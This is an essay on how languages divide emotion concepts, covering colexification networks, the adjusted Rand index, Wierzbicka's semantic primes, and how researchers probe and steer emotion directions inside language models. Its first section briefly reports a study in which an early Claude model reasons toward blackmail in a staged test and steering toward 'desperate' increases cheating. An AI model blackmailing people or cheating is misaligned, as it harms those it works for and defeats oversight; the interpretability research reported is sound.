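# Emotion Concepts Across Languages and the Emotion Labels Given to AI Systems

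## Emotion words, emotion categories and states inside a language model

English has separate words for anger and disgust, but Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, does not. Linguists, anthropologists and psychologists have long argued over whether such differences are only in vocabulary, or whether people who talk differently about emotions also understand them differently, and perhaps feel them differently. The argument has recently extended to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers now describe patterns inside them with emotion words, most of them English.

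Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a "desperate" representation is active inside an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model reasons its way towards blackmail in a staged test. Working out how much of this description is about the model and how much comes from English requires some distinctions that everyday talk about emotions tends to blur.

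### Word, concept and state

An emotion word belongs to a particular language, as "desperate" belongs to English. An emotion concept is what speakers understand by the word, including the situations that cause the emotion and the behaviour they expect from someone who has it. An emotion state is the condition that speakers use the word to describe, whether in a person or, if the word applies there at all, in a machine. A tenant who has just read an eviction notice is in some state, but whether "desperate" is the right word for it, and what a listener will expect the tenant to do next, depends on the language and its concepts.

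Sauter (2018) notes in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?* that people can have a concept without a word for it, which is why English speakers are so often delighted when they first meet the German word "Schadenfreude". It is much harder to imagine a word with no concept behind it.

People can perceive disgust and anger as separate categories of facial expression even if their language has no separate words for them. In *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories* (2011), Sauter, Le Guen and Haun tested speakers of German and Yucatec Maya. When participants named emotional faces in their own words, the German speakers distinguished disgust from anger and the Maya speakers did not. Another task, which required no naming, used series of faces that changed gradually from one expression to another. Participants saw a face and had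 to match it after a delay. People who perceive such a series in categories find it easier to tell two faces apart when the faces are on opposite sides of a boundary between expressions than when they are on the same side, even if the physical difference is equally large. Both groups showed this pattern, and it was as strong for the Maya speakers as for the German speakers.

The experiment, however, measured how people tell facial expressions apart. It gives no evidence on whether an angry Maya speaker and an angry German are in the same emotional state, and little on whether Maya speakers think of anger and disgust as one emotion. Writers on emotion have often inferred states directly from words. Sauter quotes two who did so and reached opposite conclusions. The psychologist Robert Plutchik took the presence of words like "angry" and "afraid" in all languages as a sign of universal experiences,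 while the philosopher Rom Harré concluded from diverse emotion vocabularies that there must be diverse emotions.

Some psychologists doubt that the levels are as independent as Sauter thinks. *The role of language in emotion* defends the constructionist view that concepts supported by language help make up the emotion itself. If so, people who lose access to the meaning of "disgust" and "fear" would see a wrinkled nose or wide eyes as merely unpleasant, and some experiments suggest this. Sauter reviews a study of three patients whose dementia had impaired their language. Two mixed up negative expressions more than healthy people did when they sorted photographs into piles. But the patients made only three or four piles each, against an average of 7.8 in the comparison group, and anyone who makes fewer piles will mix more faces together. Three patients are also weak evidence for a claim about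 everybody. The Maya result is evidence against the strong version of the view, that people need the words in order to perceive the categories, at least for faces. It is not evidence against the weaker version, that words influence how people judge a face after they have seen it.

### Taxonomies and natural kinds

An emotion taxonomy is a list of emotion categories used to sort things such as faces, texts, reported feelings or patterns inside a model. A vocabulary develops among speakers, whereas a researcher chooses a taxonomy for a purpose, and that choice shapes the results. In one experiment in *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, a study of the sounds people make without words, participants had to choose among 12 or 16 ready-made labels, which limited the patterns their answers could show. When people sort freely, their categories can differ from the researcher's. The photographs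 in the dementia study were supposed to represent six categories, but healthy participants sorted them into nearly eight piles.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka writes in *Language and metalanguage* (2009) that treating English emotion terms as valid tools of analysis is a roadblock in the study of emotions. Her objection is strongest when a taxonomy's users take its categories for natural kinds, not just convenient groupings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows divisions in nature and does not depend on what people want or do.

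Gold is the usual example of a natural kind. All gold has the same atomic structure, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, that structure picks out a chemical element. This shared structure makes the category useful for prediction, because a chemist who has measured the density of one pure sample knows the density of the next. Gold would form a group even if nobody had named it.

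In *Emotions Are Real*, Lisa Feldman Barrett (2012) points out that nothing in a plant's molecules or biology makes it a weed. A rose bush is a weed in a vegetable patch, and a dandelion can be a flower if someone puts it in a bouquet. People decide which plants are weeds by what they want from them, and the category works only if people agree on it. Weeds are real to anyone who has to pull them up, but the category would not exist without gardeners.

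Most actual categories are less clear-cut than the contrast between natural and conventional ones suggests. Khalidi (2024) observes in *Natural Kinds* that "married person" is a conventional category that still supports predictions, since unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy and political views. A category can therefore depend on people without being arbitrary. A single word can also cover more than one kind, as "jade" does with two distinct minerals. The philosopher John Dupré, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that the world has countless overlapping groupings, so florists and botanists can classify lilies differently without either being mistaken. If he is right, two languages could divide the emotions differently and both track something real.

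Researchers still disagree about whether human emotions such as anger and fear are natural kinds, like gold, or categories that depend on human concepts, like weeds. Barrett doubts that they are natural kinds, partly because a rat under threat may freeze, flee or attack, depending on whether it can escape, and different brain circuits support these responses. This makes it unclear which circuit is the fear circuit, and whether a defensive attack is fear or anger. She argues that emotions become real in roughly the way weeds do, when people who share a concept use it to give meaning to changes in the face, voice and body. Her opponents reply that instruments are too coarse to detect the biological signatures of emotions and that laboratory emotions are too mild to show them. Khalidi mentions an intermediate position, that "emotion" in general may be too broad to be a natural kind while "fear"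 or "sadness" is one.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists who distrust the categories often fall back on two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Arousal is how physically stirred up or calm it is. Joy has positive valence and high arousal, contentment positive valence and low arousal; terror and gloom both have negative valence but differ in arousal. Bedard, in *Is Core Affect a Natural Kind?*, examines the theory that emotions emerge from these two more basic processes. (Some psychologists call arousal "activation", a word that has a different meaning in research on language models.)

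Barrett reports that researchers can reliably measure pleasure, displeasure and arousal from facial muscles, the acoustics of the voice and the cardiovascular system, but cannot tell from the same measurements whether someone is angry, sad or happy. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so valence and arousal alone do little to distinguish them. Two languages, or a language and a model, could match closely on valence and arousal and still have different boundaries between their emotion categories.

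### Activations, probes and steering

A language model learns to predict what text comes next by training on a vast amount of mostly human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that keeping track of emotions helps with this task, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. Developers then train the model further to answer users in the role of an assistant.

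A language model handles text in small pieces, words or parts of words, and passes each piece through a series of processing layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each piece, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A concept can then correspond to a direction in that space, and the point lies further along that direction when the concept is relevant to the text. The hypothesis that many concepts work this way has a fair amount of support, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) summarises as coming from two techniques, probing and steering.

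Researchers commonly find a direction by averaging the model's activations over texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. The result is a vector, *d*. A probe then measures how far the model's activations *h* on new text extend along *d*, most simply with the product *h · d*. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an account for neuroscientists, compares such directions to rulers. Researchers call a representation "active" when the probe's reading is high.

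A high reading shows only a correlation, so the direction may accompany the concept without influencing what the model writes. Researchers test for influence by steering the model. They replace *h* with *h + m·d*, where *m* sets the strength, and check whether the model's output shifts towards the concept. If adding the "desperate" vector makes a model cheat more often, the vector has some causal role in the cheating. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear exactly why steering works.

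The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it, though researchers often use one direction for both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probe differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* describes directions that steer well but detect their concept only slightly better than random ones do. So the claims that a representation is active and that it drives the behaviour need separate evidence.

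The texts used to build emotion vectors also affect the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors in two small models with published weights, using stories the models had written. They then checked how well the second main axis of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of arousal. For the same two models, the best correlations were 0.17 and 0.21 with stories from one model, and 0.45 and 0.41 with stories from the other (a perfect match would be 1).

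When Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "desperate" representation is active at some point in a text, they mean that the model's activations there extend unusually far along a direction obtained from stories about desperate characters. They also show by steering that pushing the model along this direction changes what it does. These are claims about a concept and its effects, not yet about a state of the model. The researchers note that the representations follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how any one character feels, including the assistant. The "desperate" vector also responds when the user is the one who has received an eviction notice.

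The researchers sorted the stories by English emotion words, which determined which stories were grouped under "desperate" and which under "panicked" or "trapped". A researcher working from another language might have grouped them differently and obtained a somewhat different vector, which might have worked just as well for reading and steering the model. The success of one vector therefore does not show that its grouping fits the model better than others would. Sofroniew and colleagues say that similar methods could extract many other concepts, and they claim no special status for emotions. Presumably one could also build a vector for "footwear under $100", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a category that reflects only a buyer's budget.

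Three questions remain, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether languages divide the emotions differently, beyond the odd missing word, which linguists and anthropologists can study without reference to machines. The second is whether models reproduce one language's division even when they work in another language, which requires measurements inside models and tests of their answers. The third is whether describing a model in terms of that division implies that its categories are natural kinds, like gold, or whether a researcher could use "desperate" much as a gardener uses "weed", as a useful label that doesn't name a natural kind.

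## How 2,474 languages group emotion meanings

The Persian word *ænduh* can mean either grief or regret, while *dard*, in the Caucasus language Dargwa, can mean either grief or anxiety. The psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson, Joseph Watts and colleagues treat such overlaps as clues to how people understand emotions. Persian speakers may think of grief as close to regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (*Science*, 2019), they applied this reasoning to 2,474 spoken languages and found that language families differ widely in which emotion meanings they group together, but that all the families separate emotions mainly by valence and arousal.

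### One word for two meanings

Colexification is the use of one word for two meanings that other languages express with different words. Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* that the term covers several situations. Vietnamese *xanh* has one broad meaning that includes both blue and green. German *böse* has two related senses, "angry" and "evil". English *ear* refers to a part of the body and a part of a cereal plant only because two separate words came to sound the same.

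An accident like *ear* is not evidence of how people think. For many languages, linguists know too little about older forms of the words to tell accidents from real connections, so they look for the same colexification in unrelated languages, where the same accident is unlikely to recur. Tjuka and colleagues count a colexification only if it appears in at least three language families. Jackson and colleagues needed to describe each family separately, and this safeguard is weaker within a single family because, if two words happened to merge in an ancestral language, dozens of its descendants may have inherited the result.

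### From word lists to networks

The data came from CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications. It combines word lists that linguists have compiled for thousands of languages, each giving the local words for a set of standard meanings, which linguists write in capitals, such as TREE, ARM or GRIEF. CLICS links every list to one shared catalogue of meanings, and a program then searches each language for identical word forms under two different meanings. In *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's announcement of the results, Johann-Mattis List, one of the researchers, says that CLICS had covered only about 300 languages four years earlier.

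CLICS uses the term "concepts" for its standard meanings, which can cause confusion. Unlike an emotion concept, a standard meaning is only a label under which a linguist lists whatever word seems to fit.

Jackson and colleagues selected 24 emotion meanings. *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* (Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) adapts their selection and lists 25. Its list includes ANGER, FEAR, GRIEF, ENVY, PITY, HOPE and SHAME. It also includes GOOD, BAD and WANT, which few English speakers would call emotions, but not DISGUST.

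Fukuya and colleagues then drew a network for each of 20 language families. Each point is a meaning, and a line joins two meanings if at least one language uses the same word for both. The more languages do so, the heavier the line. Meanings can also be connected indirectly. In their example, no language has one word for both SEVERE and UGLY, but both share words with BAD, so there is a path between them. To measure such paths, they imagine a walker who moves through the network at random and is more likely to follow heavier lines. If *w(i, j)* is the number of languages that use one word for meanings *i* and *j*, the probability that the walker steps from *i* to *j* is *w(i, j)* divided by the total weight of all lines at *i*.

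A computer can then divide a network into communities, which are sets of points with more connections to each other than to the rest of the network. In Jackson and colleagues' networks, a community is a group of emotion meanings that the languages of a family tend to express with the same or overlapping words. They ran this procedure on every family and got 20 different ways of sorting the same 24 meanings.

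### The adjusted Rand index

Comparing two such sortings is harder than it looks, because the communities have no names and the number of them can differ. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids the problem by looking at pairs. For every pair of meanings, one can ask whether family A puts them in the same group and whether family B does. The formula is

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

where *S* is the number of pairs that both families group together. *E* is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance, which is the number of pairs A groups, times the number B groups, divided by the number of all possible pairs. *M* is the average of the numbers that A and B group, and it marks the score for perfect agreement. Identical sortings score 1. Sortings that agree only as much as chance predicts score about 0, and the index can fall below 0.

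Suppose family A sorts six meanings into {anger, envy}, {fear, anxiety} and {grief, regret}, while family B sorts them into {anger, envy}, {fear} and {anxiety, grief, regret}. Of the 15 possible pairs of meanings, family A groups 3 and family B groups 4, one from its set of two and three from its set of three. Both families group anger with envy and grief with regret, so they share 2 pairs. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8, and the average of 3 and 4 is 3.5. The index is therefore (2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = 1.2 / 2.7, or about 0.44.

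A plain count of agreements would have given a much higher figure, 80%, because the two families also agree on the 10 pairs that neither of them groups, which makes 12 pairs out of 15. Most of that agreement would arise between any two sortings into small groups, since both would keep most pairs apart, and the adjustment removes it. The example also shows how sensitive the index is when there are few meanings, because A and B differ only in where they put anxiety.

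### Emotions compared with colours

The average ARI for emotions between pairs of language families was 0.09, barely above chance. For example, if two families each grouped 60 of the 276 possible pairs among 24 meanings (60 is an invented number), they would have about 13 pairs in common by chance and about 17 at an ARI of 0.09.

Bad dictionaries, missing words and random variation in small samples can all make two language families look less alike than they are, so a low score could reflect a poor method. To check this, Jackson and colleagues ran the same analysis on colour words, which came from the same database and should have many of the same problems. The average for colours was 0.35. If the method could not detect similarity between families at all, colours should have scored near zero too.

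In a stricter sample of the data, the averages were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. The gap remains, but the emotion figure more than doubled while the colour figure rose only a little. This suggests that sparse data accounted for part of the apparent variation in emotions, and probably for more of it than in colours. Standard fieldwork word lists include "red" and "black" much more regularly than "envy" or "regret". The colour comparison is good evidence that the method doesn't find difference everywhere, but it doesn't settle how large the difference in emotion words is. The stricter figures are safer to quote.

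According to the institute's announcement, "surprise" is closely associated with "fear" in Austronesian languages, which are spoken from Madagascar to Polynesia. In Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai and Lao, it is associated with "hope" and "want". Jackson jokingly invites readers to imagine how speakers of each might react to people who jump out from behind the furniture and shout "surprise!". The joke relies on the assumption that a word's associations affect how its speakers react, which the study did not test.

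Language families that are closer geographically had more similar groupings. The correlations between geographic distance and similarity were −0.26 and −0.29, so distance accounts for about 7 or 8% of the variation in similarity. The researchers take the link as a sign that the variation in groupings is not random and that trade, migration, conquest and common ancestry have shaped it. Apart from the colour comparison, the link is also their best evidence against the variation being mostly dictionary error, since random errors wouldn't depend on geography.

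However, errors that vary by region could explain some of the geographic effect, though nobody has shown how much. Many of the word lists in CLICS come from surveys of a single region or language group. Tjuka and colleagues describe how linguists who work on Slavic languages, or in parts of South-East Asia, often don't ask separately for ARM and HAND because they know that the local languages use one word for both. Neighbouring families may therefore look alike partly because they were surveyed with the same questionnaire. *Patterns of Persistence and Diffusibility across the World's Languages* (2024) uses emotion colexifications to test how well such patterns persist within families and how readily they spread between languages.

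### Valence and arousal

To find what the families have in common, Jackson and colleagues asked 200 online participants to rate the emotions on valence, arousal and four other dimensions. They then tested how well each dimension predicted which meanings fell into the same group. Valence and arousal predicted the groupings far better than the other four. Kristen Lindquist, the senior researcher, is quoted by the institute as taking this as a sign that the two are "common psycho-physiological dimensions shared by all humans".

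The worked example shows how language families can agree on valence and arousal and still have an average ARI of 0.09. All six of its meanings are unpleasant, so families A and B can group them differently without either family putting a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion vectors in Claude also vary mainly along valence and arousal.

Two features of the method may have favoured valence. First, the list that Fukuya and colleagues took over suggests that GOOD and BAD were among the 24 meanings. If so, some of the "emotions" were close to being names for the two ends of the valence scale, and a language that says "my heart is good" for "I am happy" adds to the evidence that valence organises emotion words. This reflects how people talk, but it makes the result for valence less surprising than it would be for ANGER, GRIEF and HOPE alone.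 Second, the participants rated a set of meanings, not the words of the 20 families. Their ratings still predicted groupings in languages they presumably did not speak, which is hard to explain unless the meanings have something in common across families. The ratings on the four dimensions that did worse may have been less accurate for those languages, because judgements of pleasantness probably hold across languages better than subtler judgements do.

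Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) also found that words connected by colexification have similar emotional meanings, in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*.

The evidence on arousal is less consistent. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) compared English and Japanese surveys in which people reported the emotions they experienced. Specific categories corresponded closely between the two languages, with many correlations above 0.9, including those for fear, sadness and amusement. The correlation for valence was 0.74, but arousal had effectively no correlation (−0.065). The researchers conclude that valence and arousal are higher-order judgements and more specific to a culture than the categories are, nearly the reverse of what Jackson and colleagues concluded.

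Jackson and colleagues studied which meanings share a word, while the survey measured how far people agree about particular experiences. People can know that terror is more agitated than gloom and still disagree about how agitated a particular experience was. The survey covered only English and Japanese, whereas Jackson and colleagues compared 20 language families. The survey also depended on the researchers' choice of Japanese equivalents for English labels. If a translator picks the closest available word for "fear", high agreement on "fear" is partly a result of that choice. The survey therefore does not show that the categories are universal, but it does count against treating arousal as a dimension that everyone reports in the same way.

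### Missing words and a new database

CLICS has changed a good deal since 2019. The version that its makers released in 2020, CLICS³, was supposed to include only languages with words for at least 250 meanings. Its editors had applied this rule to whole datasets and not to individual languages. Tjuka and colleagues found that only 1,674 of its 3,156 language varieties met it. (A variety may be a dialect. The 3,156 varieties belong to 2,280 languages, so the 2,474 "languages" in the emotion study probably include some dialects too.)

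CLICS³ also missed some colexifications. If a word list had a single entry for ARM OR HAND, the program treated it as a third meaning, separate from ARM and HAND, and did not record that the language uses one word for both. It treated BLUE OR GREEN the same way, so it missed Vietnamese *xanh*, a textbook case of colexification. Tjuka and colleagues found 85 such broad meanings and split them, but it is unclear from their account how many concern emotions.

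The new version, CLICS⁴, appeared in 2025. It includes only language varieties with words for at least 180 of the most common meanings, and only words with a phonetic transcription.

| | CLICS³ | CLICS⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 30 | 94 |
| Language varieties | 3,156 | 3,420 |
| Language families | 200 | 249 |
| Standard meanings | 2,906 | 1,730 |
| Average number of families with a word for a meaning | 61 | 92 |
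| Colexifications found in at least three families | 4,228 | 3,985 |

CLICS⁴ lacks 1,354 of the 4,228 colexifications in CLICS³, about a third, and adds 1,111 new ones. Some of the losses must come from its shorter list of meanings, not from mistakes. Even so, losing a third of the colexifications could change any result that depends on a few dozen meanings and the links between them.

A missing line can mean either that the language has separate words for the two meanings or that nobody recorded a word for one of them. Tjuka and colleagues say that their new format distinguishes these cases, but Snee and List (2026) found that it does so only implicitly, which obscures the difference. *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection* presents their method for recovering it. This matters for emotions in particular. If fieldworkers in one language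 family asked for GRIEF and REGRET and those in another asked only for GRIEF, the two families' networks will differ even if the languages don't.

The obvious test is to repeat the comparison of 20 families on the new data, with gaps marked as gaps. In 2025 Tjuka and colleagues noted that there were no detailed studies of the new database yet. The closest thing to a rerun of the emotion study is by Fukuya and colleagues, who used the older CLICS³. They criticise Jackson and colleagues for comparing languages only through the groups that the computer found, and for paying too little attention to the position of individual emotions in the network. They ran the random walker for a thousand steps and recorded where it tended to end up. The four most frequent destinations among the emotion meanings were GOOD, WANT, BAD and LOVE, which they call central emotions. They point out that all except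 LOVE are also among Wierzbicka's semantic primes, the simple meanings that she believes every language can express.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. After a thousand steps the starting point no longer matters, and in a network of this kind the chance of ending up at a meaning depends only on the total weight of its lines. The ranking is therefore close to a count of how often each meaning shares a word with any other, including meanings unrelated to emotion. Basic words like "good" and "bad" also appear in more word lists than "envy" does, which by itself gives them more chances to be counted. Because Fukuya and colleagues pooled all languages into one network, their results also don't show whether language families differ as much as Jackson and colleagues reported.

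In *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) describe this version as a final step and say they cannot tell whether there will be a fifth, so there may be no later edition on which to rerun the study. They consider each setting in the software a somewhat arbitrary decision that may not suit a user's question, and would prefer researchers to compute colexifications themselves. Linguists still cite the emotion result. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) includes it among the evidence that colexification networks contain meaningful patterns.

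### English headings and dictionary entries

The 24 meanings have English names, which is a more basic objection that better data would not remove. Rubehn and List (2025) use the same catalogue of meanings in *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*. They maintain that its entries are independent of any language, even though the labels are "typically English", because linguists drew them up to document languages all over the world. This is plausible for TREE or HAND, which a fieldworker can point to, but harder to accept for GRIEF and REGRET, which a fieldworker has to explain, usually using another language that both the fieldworker and the speaker know.

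The Dargwa word *dard* may have a single meaning that English splits into grief and anxiety, just as Vietnamese *xanh* covers a range of colours that English splits into blue and green. Describing *dard* as a word that "links grief and anxiety" assumes that it has two separate meanings. But a Dargwa speaker need not think of grief as similar to anxiety, any more than a Vietnamese speaker need think of blue and green as two similar colours. The network shows the same line between grief and anxiety whether *dard* has one meaning or two.

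The researchers also couldn't discover a category for which the catalogue had no heading. If a word's meaning partly overlaps with GRIEF and partly with LOVE without quite matching either, the dictionary maker has to choose one, list both or leave the word out. Forcing words under English headings probably hides differences between languages more often than it creates them. The objection therefore weakens the claim of universal structure more than the claim of variation, because language families that look alike under English headings might look less alike under headings from another language.

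The word lists in CLICS also leave out other parts of an emotion concept. They record that a word can have a meaning but not how common that meaning is, so a rare or old-fashioned sense counts as much as an everyday one. Nor do they record who may use the word to whom, or what speakers expect an angry person to do.

A word's meanings are also poor evidence of what its speakers feel. In the subtitle of its announcement, the institute promises to explain "How Humans Feel Feelings", which goes far beyond what the researchers measured. Fukuya and colleagues say more carefully that they studied people's emotion concepts, not the emotions themselves. A word list would not have predicted how well Yucatec Maya speakers tell angry faces from disgusted ones.

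Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked on the emotion study, make a broader case for the method in *From Text to Thought*. They estimate that about 5% of people speak English as a first language, while English speakers probably account for more than 99% of the language-analysis research in psychology journals. A study of thousands of languages, even one that uses English headings, reaches people whom psychologists usually ignore. Jackson and colleagues also say that language analysis should complement surveys, experiments and brain imaging, not replace them. This is reasonable, and it implies that the 2019 result needs confirmation from methods that involve speakers.

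An older study shows that results depend heavily on how researchers treat a shared word. In *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999) searched dictionaries of 64 languages for 25 categories of emotion. They took the categories from an earlier study in which American undergraduates rated English emotion nouns for similarity. They counted a language as having a category if its dictionary had a translation for any of that category's English words.

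Every language had words for anger and guilt. Four more categories (adoration, alarm, amusement and depression) also appeared everywhere, though in some languages one of them shared its word with another category. Every language had at least 15 of the 25 categories, and 22 languages had all of them. Disgust, which many psychologists regard as a basic emotion, was much less widespread. Hupka and colleagues inferred that languages name emotions in a roughly fixed order, as the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had proposed for colours, and that people may first have needed emotion words to control each other's behaviour. But they used modern dictionaries, so they were guessing the order from which categories are common today.

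Hupka and colleagues noticed many cases of colexification. In 13 of the languages, one word covered both envy and jealousy. In Bororo, a language of Brazil, one word covered both fear and dread, which belong to two of the 25 categories, alarm and anxiety. They counted Bororo as having both categories, whereas Jackson and colleagues would use such a word to link the two meanings. The same dictionary entry therefore supports universality in one study and can support variation in the other. Hupka and colleagues also could not detect distinctions that English lacks. They mention that Cree, an indigenous language of Canada, has about 30 verbs for anger according to its cause, including one for being angry from walking, but their results record only that Cree has the anger category.

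Hupka and colleagues defended dictionaries against anthropologists who doubt that emotion words have equivalents in other languages. They observed that millions of people learn foreign languages from dictionaries and communicate successfully. They also cited an experiment in which Americans and Japanese judged the similarity of 15 emotion terms. The two groups shared 66% of the structure in their judgements, and only 6% was specific to one culture. The rest came from measurement error and differences between individuals. This is a much smaller cultural effect than an ARI of 0.09 suggests, though the experiment covered 15 words that its researchers had already paired as translations. Hupka and colleagues accepted that finding a matching word in a dictionary does not prove that people use it in the same way. The Cree word for "torment", for instance, means making someone suffer, while the Quechua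 word means the suffering itself.

### How well other words align

Emotion words might vary across languages because emotions are unusual, or because most vocabulary varies more than dictionaries suggest. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) examined this in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, which covers 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They compared semantic neighbourhoods, the sets of words closest to a given word in meaning, rather than looking for shared words. A word and its translation align well if their neighbours are also translations of each other.

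Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best. Words in these groups depend closely on one another for their meaning, as "seven" does on "six" and "eight". Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned less well. The differences between languages were substantial but partly predictable from shared culture, history and geography, much as Jackson and colleagues found for emotions. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis and colleagues (2023) compared meanings in Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and in English essays by 38,500 speakers of the same languages. They report that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, and that both vary with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. This suggests that emotion words, which are mostly abstract, would vary more than words for objects.

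Words for natural kinds align less well across languages than words for numbers do, so low agreement between vocabularies is compatible with real divisions in nature. The low ARI for emotions is good evidence that language families group emotion meanings differently, but very little evidence about whether anger is more like gold, a natural kind, or more like a weed, a category based on human interests.

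## Wierzbicka's comparison of sadness in English and Russian

Jackson and colleagues compared thousands of languages under English headings such as GRIEF and REGRET. When their results came out, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who was not involved in the study, cautioned against using English as the default language for analysing emotion concepts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Meanings Behind Words for Emotions Aren’t Universal, Study Finds*. She had argued this for more than thirty years. She considers "sadness", "anger" and the word "emotion" itself to be products of English. She proposes defining all such words using a small set of simple meanings that she believes people can express in any language.

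### English words as scientific terms

Psychologists who look for basic human emotions usually end up with a list of English words. In *Human emotions: universal or culture-specific?* (1986), Wierzbicka doubted that Polish-speaking psychologists would have thought to include "disgust", because Polish, her first language, has no exact equivalent.

In *Talking about emotions*, Wierzbicka (1992) called happiness, fear and anger cultural artefacts of English, just as *song* is an artefact of Ifaluk, spoken on a Pacific atoll, and *liget* of Ilongot, spoken in the Philippines. English speakers can easily see that *liget* would be an odd category to apply to all people. She thinks "anger" is equally unsuitable, and that English speakers don't notice only because the word is their own.

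Wierzbicka (1998) then applied the argument to Russian, a much better documented language, in *“Sadness” and “anger” in Russian*. She observes that "sad" and "angry" have no exact equivalents in Russian, and that the Russian words *grust'*, *pečal'* and *serdit'sja* have none in English. She accepts that sadness and anger may occur in all cultures, but says that English speakers are the ones who find them there, and that observers who start from another language will probably find something else.

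In the same paper she claims that nobody can identify emotions without words. This stronger claim fits badly with the experiment on Yucatec Maya speakers, who perceived angry and disgusted faces as separate categories although they used no separate words for them. The experimenters had already chosen the faces by their own categories, but that doesn't explain why the Maya speakers perceived the same boundary.

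The word "emotion" raises the same difficulty. English speakers call hunger a feeling but not an emotion, because they expect an emotion to involve thought as well as feeling. The ordinary German word *Gefühl* covers feelings of both cold and loneliness. A researcher who studies "the emotions" therefore starts from a distinction made in English but not in everyday German.

Technical vocabulary doesn't solve this problem, because technical English is still a variety of English and partly reflects how its speakers categorize things. Enfield and Wierzbicka (2002) make this point in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the body in descriptions of emotion. They suggest starting from simpler concepts such as FEEL and BODY, which are universal or nearly so. Another researcher compared "emotion" with the Latin terms *passio* and *affectus* and also found FEEL the most convincing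 candidate for a universal, according to *Browsing results for Emotions*, NSM Approach's online bibliography of work in Wierzbicka's tradition.

Wierzbicka grew more confident in her simple vocabulary over the years. In 1992 she described it as universal "or near-universal" and called the universality of emotions an open issue. By 2009 she was promising that the vocabulary would free researchers from the "shackles" of English psychological terms and let them study emotions from a culture-independent perspective. Whether it can do so depends on how independent of English it is.

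### Semantic primes

The vocabulary is called the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, or NSM. Its basic units are semantic primes, meanings that nobody can define in simpler terms. One prime is GOOD. Attempts to define "good" soon lead to "desirable" or "satisfactory", which are harder words.

*Exploring “happiness” and “pain” across languages and cultures* (Goddard and Ye, 2014) lists 65 primes, including I, SOMEONE, PEOPLE, KNOW, THINK, WANT, FEEL, GOOD, BAD, DO, HAPPEN, BECAUSE and NOT. To qualify as a prime, a meaning must resist definition and have an equivalent in all or most languages. Wierzbicka, Cliff Goddard and their colleagues have drawn up comparable tables of primes for about 30 languages. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for the primes in more than 90 languages.

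The equivalent of a prime can be a word, part of a word or a fixed phrase, and it can have other meanings too. In many languages the word for FEEL also means "taste", "smell" or "hold an opinion", and in some it is the same word as HEAR. Goddard and Wierzbicka devised 150 standard sentences that researchers can use to find the right expression.

The theory also includes rules for combining primes. It holds that people can say in any language that someone feels something good or bad, feels it towards another person, or feels it in a part of the body. They can also report a thought as if quoting it ("this someone thinks like this: ..."). The shared grammar excludes the English construction "I think that she's at home", which expresses an opinion, because many languages lack it.

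The list is not final. The researchers added DON'T WANT as a separate prime between 2004 and 2014, although one might have expected NOT and WANT to be enough. Such changes can improve the theory, but definitions written with the old list may change too.

### How an explication works

An explication defines a word in a short text made of primes. For an emotion word, the central part is a typical thought, which NSM researchers call a cognitive scenario. The lecture slides *Emotions* (Santos, 2015) give roughly the following explication of "X was happy".

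1. X felt something because of a thought.
2. People sometimes think that good things have happened to them, that they wanted such things to happen, and that they want nothing else now.
3. A person who thinks this feels something good.
4. X felt something like this, because X thought something like this.

The second and third lines describe a typical case, and the fourth compares X with it. The comparison uses "like" because X need not have had exactly this thought. The explication of "disappointed" has the same structure. In its typical case, a person thinks that they expected something good, felt good because of it, and now know that it will not happen, and this thought makes them feel bad.

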